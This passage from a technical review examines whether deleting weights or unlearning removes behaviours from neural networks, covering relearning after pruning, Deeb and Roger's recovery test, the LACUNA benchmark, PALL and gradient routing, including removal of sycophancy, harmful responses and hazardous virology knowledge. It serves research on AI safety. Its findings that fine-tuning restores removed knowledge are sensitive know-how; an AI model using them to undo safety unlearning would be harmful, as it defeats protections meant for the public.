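DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability after the deletion and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. On place names alone, its score in one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941. The study is weaker evidence that the ability survived deletion than these scores suggest, though it is often used as a reason for pessimism about deletion. The retraining data contained about 7,000 labelled place names, so the model was trained again on the deleted task itself. The study also did not compare it with a model that had never learned the task. The original models had needed only three epochs to learn the task after general pretraining, so recovering in two is not clearly faster than learning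 it anew.

DistilBERT's score for all names collapsed, so the deletion wasn't specific to place names either. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the place-name neurons, so the ranking can't have identified the neurons most important to the model. Lo and colleagues point out that recovery was slower after random deletion, but the randomly pruned model had much more to recover, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069).

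After retraining, the neurons that responded strongly to place names were distributed differently across the layers. Before deletion, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of these neurons, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already responded to something similar. To test this, they compared the words that most activated a neuron before and after retraining. For one neuron in DistilBERT, these words initially included "Egyptian", "Bronze" and "1970". After two epochs they included "Egyptian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they again included "Bronze".

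The evidence for priming is only suggestive. Similarity varied widely between neurons, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. When they repeated the experiment with names of people, one neuron that had responded to "exist", "investment" and "dog" came to respond to "Hoover" and "Spencer", which looks like ordinary learning by an available neuron. But that neuron still responded to "exist". Even without priming, if remaining neurons take on the target alongside their old functions, deleting the target a second time is likely to do more damage to the network's other behaviours.

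### Do the mathematics and Python results conflict?

Siam and colleagues found that their mathematics and coding models collapsed without the 10% of neurons most selective for each model's speciality, but they tested recovery only in models that had lost their *least* selective neurons.

Fine-tuning made two passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems or 7,000 coding examples. It used LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The table shows the most heavily pruned models, which had lost about 35% of their feed-forward neurons. The last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restored.

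| Model | Original accuracy | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 47% |
| Coding, 7B | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| Coding, 1.5B | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 43% |

Fine-tuning also made the models more stable. After the heaviest pruning, the larger mathematics model failed to stop or repeated itself in nearly every response, sometimes after giving the right answer. Fine-tuning reduced this to 18% of responses. Siam and colleagues had physically removed the neurons, so the improvement had to come from the rest of the network and the weights that LoRA added.

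The paper reports no fine-tuning of the models that had collapsed. Fine-tuning those models would have been the interesting test of whether deletion lasts, because they had lost the neurons most specific to mathematics or coding. The recovery results show that a model can compensate for losing neurons that mattered relatively little to its speciality.

Michaud and colleagues seem at first to contradict the idea that such rankings matter. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, aiming to preserve its ability to predict Python code. They removed the components with the lowest attribution scores on Python, then trained the model on more Python. In a second version, they removed the same number of components at random.

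The model pruned by attribution had a lower loss at first than the randomly pruned model, but training closed the gap. In one comparison, the model pruned by attribution took 5,365 training steps to return to the original model's loss of about 1.3. By then, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that Llama doesn't have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that attribution can find.

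This qualification matters because attribution poorly predicted the effect of removing some components. Besides neurons, they pruned dimensions of the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between a language model's layers. When they checked the attribution scores by deleting components one at a time, the scores' correlation with the resulting damage (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for these dimensions. Choosing dimensions by attribution was therefore almost the same as choosing them at random. The comparison would have been more informative if it had used only neurons.

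The two studies mostly measure different things, but both found that, before any retraining, choosing components by their relevance to the task worked better than choosing at random. Siam and colleagues don't report retraining randomly pruned models, but Michaud and colleagues found that the choice made no difference after long retraining. A ranking can therefore identify the neurons a network currently uses for a task without identifying neurons it needs to relearn that task.

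Neither study tested whether a network can relearn a skill after losing the neurons for that skill, because pruning was meant to preserve Python, as well as mathematics and coding in the recovery tests. A direct test would delete the 10% of neurons most selective for mathematics from one copy of a mathematics model and a random 10% from another, then retrain both on mathematics. If the two recovered equally well, the deletion would have removed the model's current way of doing mathematics without reducing its ability to learn another.

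### The dilemma of recovery training

Deleting the subnetwork usually harms the tasks the network is meant to keep. Training the network again is a natural way to repair them, but it may also bring back the deleted behaviour.

In the earlier example of a network with 100 weights, the masks for tasks A and B share ten weights. Suppose those ten process the input for both tasks. If the owner deletes all of A's mask, B loses them too, and recovery training on B has to rebuild the processing in other weights, which also restores a step that A needs. The 20 weights that are only in A's mask are still zero, but any backup copy of A that had lost its input may start working again.

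The owner could instead delete only the weights that A alone uses. B should then need much less repair, but the network could still use the ten shared weights to relearn A. More overlap makes the choice harder because it increases both how much repair B needs and how much of A that repair might restore.

It helps to measure the target throughout recovery training. If B recovers well before A begins to return, the owner can stop training in between. If they return together, the tasks probably depend on the same processing, and stopping early will leave B damaged. Lo and colleagues suggest that owners may have to edit a model repeatedly during retraining to keep a concept from reappearing. That could work, but each new deletion may damage the retained tasks again.

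A low score on the target behaviour may not justify stopping, because ordinary tests can miss a behaviour that is close to returning. Briefly training a separate copy of the network on the target behaviour would show whether recovery training had made that behaviour easier to relearn.

### Why fixing deleted weights at zero isn't enough

Training normally adjusts every weight, including those at zero, so an individually deleted weight can become nonzero again at the next step. To prevent this, the owner can reset the deleted weights to zero after each update or remove them from the network altogether.

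Whole neurons are often a special case if deletion zeroes their biases as well as their weights, as in the method of Pochinkov and Schoots. For a neuron with one input *x*, incoming weight *w*, bias *b* and outgoing weight *v*, the contribution to the next layer is

*v* × *f*(*wx* + *b*)

where *f* is the neuron's fixed function. In most language models *f*(0) is 0. The gradient for *v* is proportional to *f*(*wx* + *b*), which is now zero, and the gradients for *w* and *b* are proportional to *v*, which is also zero. Ordinary training therefore can't revive the neuron, even if nobody fixes its weights in place.

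The deleted behaviour can return through other weights even if the deleted ones are fixed at zero. Suppose a network's answer on task A is (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>) × *x*, with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0. Deleting *w*<sub>1</sub> and fixing it at zero makes the answer zero. If the network then trains on A, the gradient raises *w*<sub>2</sub> exactly as it would have raised *w*<sub>1</sub>, and training stops when *w*<sub>2</sub> reaches 1, which restores the original answer. Real networks are more complicated, but a large one has many weights that receive similar gradients.

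Keeping the deleted weights at zero prevents training from simply reversing the deletion. How much protection this gives depends on the weights that remain. Frankle and Carbin's digit network could learn its task well with only about 3% of its weights, so a deletion that leaves 99% of a network is unlikely to leave too few weights to relearn the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues removed only about one weight in ten million in their sycophancy deletion. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who download it can also retrain it without keeping any of them at zero.

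### Is the information still in the weights?

Deeb and Roger wanted a test that would show whether information remained in a model without teaching it that information again. They start from a strict definition. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is completely gone, the model's weights should give no clue to the answer. In mathematical terms,

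*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, *U*(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so they estimate it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of different historical events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
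3. Retrain the model on about four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

The retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, because they are independent of the ones it sees. If it gets them right anyway, unlearning had only hidden them, and retraining on some of the facts had undone the hiding for all. Deeb and Roger calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

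The main tests were on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to do worse on the target and well on other text. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, counting only versions that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material. Many of the target facts still came back when RMU was set so high that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

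These rates slightly overstate how much the retraining recovered, because the questions had four options and guessing would get a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. That is about 80% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still a very poor result for unlearning.

The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing could account for most of that recovery, since a model that had never seen the birth years answered up to 31.2% correctly after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset,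 but the result is a good reason not to judge an unlearning method solely on facts researchers have just taught a model.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on some of them.

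A low recovery rate is less conclusive than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The choice of training settings also matters. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After an extensive search, they found settings that restored accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

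More recent work supports their main conclusion. Xiang and colleagues recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge without retraining, and in *Beyond Data Filtering* and *Exclusive Unlearning* the forgetting did not withstand fine-tuning.

Almost all of this evidence comes from methods that adjust weights gradually, and Deeb and Roger didn't test pruning. Deletion could do better in one respect, since setting a weight to zero destroys whatever its value encoded. But it leaves copies elsewhere intact, and repeated searches by Bayazit and colleagues suggest that language models have plenty of other routes to the same facts. In Bayazit and colleagues' test with common-sense questions, the fully retrained model scored 39%, against 43% for the intact one. That is a recovery rate of 91%, or 83% of the margin over guessing. This isn't a strict test of recovery, because common-sense facts can often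 be worked out from one another, but it gives little reason to expect pruning to be much more thorough than gradual methods.

The test also isn't easy to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger note that it would be hard to divide coding into parts so independent that practising some wouldn't teach the others. Relearning speed is still the more practical measure for a skill, provided there is a suitable network for comparison. Orgad and colleagues had only a partial comparison, because their unpruned models had already learned to write harmful responses. Their pruned models recovered some of that ability after training on harmful examples.

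## How can one tell whether the right weights were deleted?

A lower score on the target task is weak evidence that the right weights were deleted, because damage almost anywhere in a network can lower a score. The deletion may have removed weights that every task uses, or too many weights from a sensitive layer. It may also have cut off the inputs or outputs of the weights that perform the task and left those weights intact.

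### Controls for a deletion experiment

The table lists the main controls for an experiment that deletes task A's mask to see whether A fails and task B survives.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | Deletes the same number of random weights from each layer | Losing that many weights from those layers would harm A anyway |
| Matched magnitude | Deletes other weights of similar magnitude | The mask contains mostly large weights, which matter for everything |
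| Next-ranked weights | Deletes the weights just below the cut-off in the ranking | Any weights with fairly high scores would do |
| Related tasks | Tests A's closest neighbours after the original deletion | The deletion removed something broader than A |
| Double dissociation | Deletes B's mask and tests both tasks | A is more fragile than B |

One random mask isn't enough for comparison, because random masks vary in how much they harm A. If the experimenter draws 99 random masks and A's mask harms A more than all of them, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

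Random masks are also a weak comparison when the deletion is tiny. A language model can lose a random 0.001% of its weights with almost no effect, so deleting nearly any set of influential weights would have a larger one. The next-ranked weights are usually a much harder test, since they were selected by the same scoring method. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the next-ranked weights, harmfulness also fell, though by less than when they deleted the top-ranked ones. This result supports the ranking but suggests that the cut-off excluded some weights that contribute to harmfulness.

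Choosing which related tasks to test takes some judgement. A general exam will rarely reveal that a model has lost a neighbouring ability. For example, deleting the weights linked to sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

### Deleting each task in turn

Suppose deleting task A's mask lowers performance on A from 90% to 40% and leaves B at 88%. This may only mean that A is fragile. Damage that barely affects a simple task can ruin one that needs ten exact steps, so deleting almost any weights might give the same pattern. But if deleting B's mask also lowers B and leaves A at 90%, fragility can't explain both results. The LSTM that added two separate pairs of numbers passed this test almost perfectly, but the one that added and multiplied failed because deleting either mask destroyed both operations.

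Failing the test doesn't prove that the mask was wrong. If A is a step in B, deleting exactly the right weights for A will harm B too.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that the deleted weights are specialised for behaviour A. Suppose that in Jonas and Kording's simulated games console, removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only a different game. This would be a perfect double dissociation, even though both transistors did small general jobs.

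Many studies support a claim that a behaviour is located in one part of a network by changing that part and observing that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lists three questions this leaves open: whether stronger evidence of location predicts a more successful change, whether the change had to be made there, and whether changing another part would have worked better.

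### Storing facts in known weights

One could instead check a mask against the weights that an attribution method picks out. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this circular in *LACUNA*, because it measures only the agreement between two methods, neither of which is known to be right. Methods can easily share a flaw. For example, any two that rely on the slope of the loss will tend to miss the same weights.

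LACUNA, a set of test models published in July 2026, avoids the problem by fixing where the facts go before training on them. Boglioni and colleagues used open models with one billion and seven billion weights, and the facts were the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They placed them like this:

1. Divide the people into six groups.
2. Give each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no weight in two groups. The word embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of the model are excluded.
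3. Continue the model's pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person may change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text may change any weight.
4. Train the last two blocks to answer questions, using 150 of the people.

Groups with only 1% or 2% of the weights could not memorise the details reliably. The researchers then chose people whose details the model had memorised. They made three groups the target and chose three to keep. The target's mask therefore covers 15% of the eligible weights.

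The experiment compared three unlearning methods with an "oracle". SimNPO trains the whole model to avoid the target answers. AlphaEdit changes certain MLP layers in a way meant to leave other facts unchanged, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. The oracle is given the target's mask and trains only the weights in it, so that the model does worse on the target and well on the rest.

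To measure precision, they scored every weight by how the method had changed it, then calculated the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random one outside it. This probability is 0.5 for a method that ignores the mask. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model.

| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |
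| Target details still predicted correctly | 37% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Other details predicted correctly | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU score (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |

None of the three methods found the right weights. The figures were almost the same for birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences, even though each method's changes were scored in whichever of several ways favoured it most. The test disadvantages AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose whole layers or modules, because the masks are scattered evenly over individual weights and no layer or module is more correct than another. The two methods were no more precise within the components they chose, but they might do better on facts that a model had concentrated in a few layers.

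A method could also score well without being precise. MemFlex matched the oracle on every measure in the table except precision, but the model then gave almost no probability to the details it should have kept, even when they were still its top prediction. The test of what survives is also fairly lenient, because the details to keep were always of a different type from the target. Some methods had done badly when both sets contained the same type, and deletion is most likely to harm such closely related details.

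The advantage of precision was clearer after more training. Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details, then asked them up to 200 times for the details of each of 100 target people. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

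They conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The experiment doesn't show this because it has no control that applies the oracle's training method to a *random* 15% of the weights. The oracle's success might come partly from its training method, or from changing only a small part of the model, rather than from changing the right part.

### Does the right location help?

The doubts first arose in research on model editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, stores 652 facts. In one example, they added noise to the subject of "The Space Needle is in the city of", which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back.

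If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had the largest effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in the layer that editors normally use. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

The main editing method worked over 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where the choice of layer left much more variation unexplained. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, so finding where a fact is stored need not reveal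 the best place to change it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using questions about fictitious authors. They first used three localisation methods to choose 10% of the "value vectors", the outgoing weights of neurons in the MLP layers, and applied unlearning only to those. In both models they tested, a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lead over the best of the three methods was tiny (0.529 against 0.525, where higher is better).

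The localisation methods might simply have chosen badly, so Lee and colleagues then ran the comparison that LACUNA lacks:

1. Train a model on the facts to keep.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and teach the model the target facts by changing only those.
3. Apply unlearning to that region in one copy of the model, and to a different random 10% in another.

Targeting the correct region had no detectable advantage over targeting the wrong one. The researchers compared the two regions using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With only five random seeds, they could have missed a small benefit, but the averages for the two regions were very close, and the wrong region's was sometimes better.

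This is strong evidence that changing a model's outputs doesn't require training the correct region. It is weaker evidence about erasure, because the model was measured immediately after unlearning. Training the wrong region could hide a fact that training the right region would remove, and the two models would look the same until someone retrained them. Lee and colleagues also point out that facts confined to 10% of the value vectors may behave differently from facts learned in ordinary training.

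### Evidence that the choice of location matters

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing, which measures effects on the output, is the wrong way to choose which weights to change. To name an athlete's sport, a model first retrieves the sport from the athlete's name, mostly in early MLP layers, and later components turn this information into an answer. Tracing tends to pick the later components, and training those can block one way of giving the answer while leaving the information itself intact.

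To find the retrieval stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the model's activity at each layer. They chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. Then they trained only the chosen components to make the model unlearn which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

| Components trained | Original question | Multiple choice |
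|---|---|---|
| Retrieval layers | 0% | 11% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Chosen by attribution | 0% | 77% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |

The attribution row shows why a target needs testing in more than one format. The model seemed to have lost the knowledge when asked the original question, but it could still use that knowledge to answer most of the multiple-choice questions.

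The case for the retrieval layers is less clear. With four options, random guessing would get about 25% right. The model got only 11% right, which suggests that it still contained some information about the right answers. Training all the MLP layers gave a score closer to 25%.

Guo and colleagues also edited models to change the sports they associated with selected athletes, then applied Deeb and Roger's test by retraining the models on half of the original facts. As much as 63% of the old knowledge came back after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. But editing random components, or the whole model, was competitive with editing the retrieval layers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tracing often picks a bad place to edit than that the retrieval layers are a uniquely good one.

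*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also reports a benefit from choosing the weights well. Its method identifies the critical weights for a set of examples and fine-tunes only those weights on the data to keep. It balanced unlearning and accuracy better than earlier methods.

### Choosing weights by the effect of changing them

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat location as only one input in deciding where to intervene. They taught a Qwen model invented facts through either its own weights or added LoRA weights. Using a localisation score, they could identify almost perfectly which of the two held a fact (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But unlearning through the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and the weights that stored a fact were the better place to intervene for only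 17.

This is a weaker test of location than it seems, because LoRA weights respond to training differently from a model's own weights. A general advantage for LoRA would produce this result even if location mattered a good deal among weights of the same kind.

Their alternative is to score each group of weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted harm) / (size of nonspecific change + ε)

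Predicted harm is the larger of the expected damage to the retained data and the expected damage to other protected behaviour, or zero if neither is expected to suffer. Nonspecific change is the effect on neutral text, and ε is a tiny constant, as in selective pruning. Each prediction multiplies the slope of a loss by the change the unlearning step would make.

This score, combined with a later check on whether to swap some of the weights, beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons on a set of facts about fictitious authors. But it beat random selection by only 0.005 to 0.007, and random selection beat seven of the other nine methods, which fits Lee and colleagues' findings. On the LACUNA models, the method beat the alternatives selected for comparison with two unlearning objectives. With a third, several simpler methods did better, and Qian and colleagues found that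 the ranking depended on the type of personal detail and the random seed.

Attribution scores estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero, which is what deletion does. The rules that weakened sycophancy and harmful responses therefore don't depend on the deleted weights storing the behaviour.

### Zeroing weights instead of training them

Almost all the evidence on both sides comes from training the chosen weights, and zeroing them could give different results. Training can move a weight to any value, so it can override a fact using a large enough region almost anywhere in the model. The choice of weights might matter more for deletion, which can only set them to zero. Even so, there may be no single right set to delete, since Bayazit and colleagues searched repeatedly and found masks that barely overlapped but suppressed the same facts.

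Knowing where training stored a fact may not help much with deletion either. In LACUNA, the target weights already served other functions before the model learned the facts. Setting these weights, 15% of those eligible, to zero would remove those functions too and could easily wreck the model. Restoring their values from before the model learned the facts would be closer to erasure, although ordinary text also changed these weights during the same training.

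Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, give more direct support for targeting particular weights. They identified vectors of weights that seem to encode specific concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly disabling these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to recover it.

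Guo and colleagues also tested zeroing by training deletion masks within the components each method had chosen. Masks in the components chosen by tracing or attribution needed far fewer deletions than masks in the retrieval layers to stop the model from naming basketball, but only the masks in the retrieval layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. On a second set of facts, the methods did not differ significantly in tests with reworded prompts and similar facts.

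When a mask is learned with a sparsity penalty, the penalty favours whichever weights suppress the target with the fewest deletions. The basketball result suggests that these may be the weights that produce the answer in one format, so a mask's small size is poor evidence that it found the weights that store the knowledge.

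## Can a network be trained so that a behaviour is easy to delete?

Researchers can train a network so that a chosen behaviour depends mainly on known weights, and deleting those weights then does fairly little harm to other abilities. This has worked in image networks and in language models that are tiny by current standards. However, someone usually has to choose the behaviour before training and label data for it.

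### Deleting a task from PackNet

In PackNet, each new task uses all the weights of the earlier tasks, so the damage from deleting a task's weights depends on when the network learned that task. The table shows this for the 25-weight filter in Mallya and Lazebnik's illustration.

| Weights deleted | Left of task 1's mask | Left of task 2's mask | Left of task 3's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten trained for task 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
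| The ten trained for task 2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
| The five trained for task 3 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 25 |

Deleting the last task doesn't harm the others, because no other mask contains its weights. Deleting task 1 removes half of the weights that task 2 uses, and probably the more important half. In the real experiments, task 1 was ImageNet. A new output layer on top of the unchanged ImageNet features identified 63% of birds correctly, compared with 77% for a network trained fully on birds, so deleting the ImageNet weights would remove most of what the bird task relies on.

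An owner who expects to delete a task could train the network on it last, but can do this for only one task. Deleting a task's mask while keeping its weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the weights still hold what the network learned.

### Resetting a subnetwork on request

Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, designed a method called PALL for networks that learn tasks in sequence and may have to forget any of them. Unlike PackNet, it lets each new task choose which earlier weights to reuse. To learn a task, it works like this:

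1. Give every weight an importance score for the task. The mask keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer, for example 10%.
2. Train the scores and the weights together. The mask can include weights from earlier tasks, but training changes only the free ones.
3. Freeze the weights in the mask, and give all unused weights new random values so that they hold no trace of the task.
4. Store a few training images, along with the network's outputs for them.

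To delete a task, PALL gives new random values to the weights that the task trained, and leaves alone any that it borrowed from earlier tasks. Later tasks may have borrowed some of the reset weights. PALL repairs these tasks by retraining only the borrowed weights, usually for 50 steps, on the later tasks' stored images:

loss = error on the stored images + 0.5 × (squared distance from the stored outputs)

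It then discards the deleted task's mask and images.

Özdenizci and colleagues split three image collections into tasks: CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each, and TinyImageNet into 20 tasks of ten classes each. Each run included three deletions at random points, and the table shows averages over 20 runs. To delete a task from PackNet, they discarded its mask but left its weights in place.

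| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining tasks, PALL | 94.3% | 72.4% | 62.1% |
| Remaining tasks, PackNet | 94.8% | 75.0% | 60.5% |
| Remaining tasks, a separate network for each | 95.2% | 73.2% | 61.7% |
| Deleted tasks, PackNet | 75.8% | 58.2% | 50.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in other tasks per deletion, PALL (points) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

PALL did almost as well as separate networks, which make deletion trivial but take up far more space. For CIFAR-100, ten separate networks need 813 MB, while one shared network with ten masks needs 107 MB.

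Skipping the repair lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100's remaining tasks only slightly, from 72.4% to 70.2%. One reason is that later tasks reused few of the deleted weights. On average, 1% to 4% of the network's weights needed repair, about a fifth of the size of one task's subnetwork.

The damage to the remaining tasks adds up over many deletions. In a version with 100 two-class tasks, each with a mask that kept 1% of the weights, accuracy on the remaining tasks was 85.9% after three deletions and 81.4% after 50. Özdenizci and colleagues also tried subnetworks of the same size that shared no weights, which scored 83.8%. Deleting one of those can't harm another, so their score should stay at about that level however many tasks are deleted. Sharing weights therefore improves accuracy only when few tasks are deleted.

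### Is the unlearning exact?

Özdenizci and colleagues claim that PALL guarantees exact unlearning, meaning that the resulting network is indistinguishable from one never trained on the deleted task. This looks right for the most recent task, because no other task has reused its weights and resetting them undoes the training. The claim is doubtful for an earlier task whose weights a later one reused.

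Suppose training on task 1 sets a weight *a* to 3. The correct output for task 2 is 6*x*, which the network computes as *a* × *b* × *x* by reusing *a* and training a new weight *b* to 2. The owner then deletes task 1, which resets *a* to, say, 0.5. The repair trains *a* on task 2's stored examples until *a* × 2 × *x* equals 6*x*, which returns *a* to 3. The repair therefore recovers the exact value learned from task 1 without using any images from task 1.

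The information survived in *b*, which task 2 had fitted to the old value of *a*. PALL doesn't reset the later tasks' own weights or choose their masks again. The repair also trains the network to reproduce those tasks' stored outputs, which came from a network that contained task 1's weights. A network that had never seen task 1 would have had different weights, masks and outputs.

A real network can usually do a task with many different sets of values, and 50 steps is a short repair, so the repair would restore much less than in this example. Özdenizci and colleagues checked that the repaired weights had not returned to their old values and report average differences of about 0.002 to 0.02. But a nonzero difference doesn't show that the new values are independent of the old ones. For the deleted tasks, they list PALL's result as "exact" instead of giving a measured accuracy. The guarantee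 would be much more convincing if they had tried to tell the repaired networks apart from networks that had never learned the task.

### Gradient routing

PALL needs training data that arrive as separate tasks, but a language model learns from one mixture of text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) confines what a network learns from part of such a mixture to chosen weights. The whole network processes every example, but when the gradient flows back, a mask multiplies it by one where learning is allowed and by zero where it isn't. The researcher picks the mask for each example, so text about viruses, for instance, can train only one small region. LACUNA used a similar restriction to place facts in known weights.

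They first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A new decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation would not have happened without the routing, since a network trained only on one group of digits can encode the other group quite well.

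To test deletion, researchers trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories. The target was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The researchers added extra neurons to the model, routed selected words in the target stories to those neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons. A very short round of training on other stories repaired some of the damage.

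The natural alternative is data filtering, which leaves the target stories out of training. When every target story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the behaviour than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 target stories. However, the routed model was worse at ordinary stories, and routing more data made it worse still. With complete labels, and after adjustment for this general damage, it resisted relearning no better than a model treated with RMU.

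Cloud and colleagues call the advantage with incomplete labels "absorption". Training on labelled forest stories creates neurons in the chosen region that help predict any forest story, including unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training pushes the other weights less towards learning about forests.

In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This is good evidence for absorption, but it also suggests a risk, because deleting a region that has absorbed more than the target will remove the extra material too.

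The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons harmed the model more on ordinary web text, where perplexity rose nearly sevenfold, than on text about hazardous biology, where it rose more than fivefold.

The selectivity appeared only after more training. After 32 steps on ordinary text and then 20 on two examples of hazardous biology, the model's perplexity was about 20% higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology and 3% higher on ordinary text. Leaving out the 20 routed words hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But a 20% rise in perplexity is far from the loss of a capability, and training on two examples is a very mild test of relearning.

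Gradient routing can also separate behaviours in the everyday sense. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. The trainer could see which one the agent had reached in only some cases, and these were routed to a "diamond" module or a "ghost" module. With 5% of cases visible, the diamond module alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many visible cases. This works only if the remaining module can act sensibly alone, which is hard to guarantee in a more complicated agent.

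### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* improves on gradient routing with a method called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Kind of text | When the model makes predictions | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
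| Labelled as text to keep | The reserved weights are zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All |

Setting the reserved weights to zero for some of the text trains the model to work without them. This is probably why deletion didn't severely damage this model, although it did severely damage the virology model. The method also directly blocks updates to the other weights. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked the gradient at the neurons' outputs, which disrupts learning elsewhere and still lets some information through.

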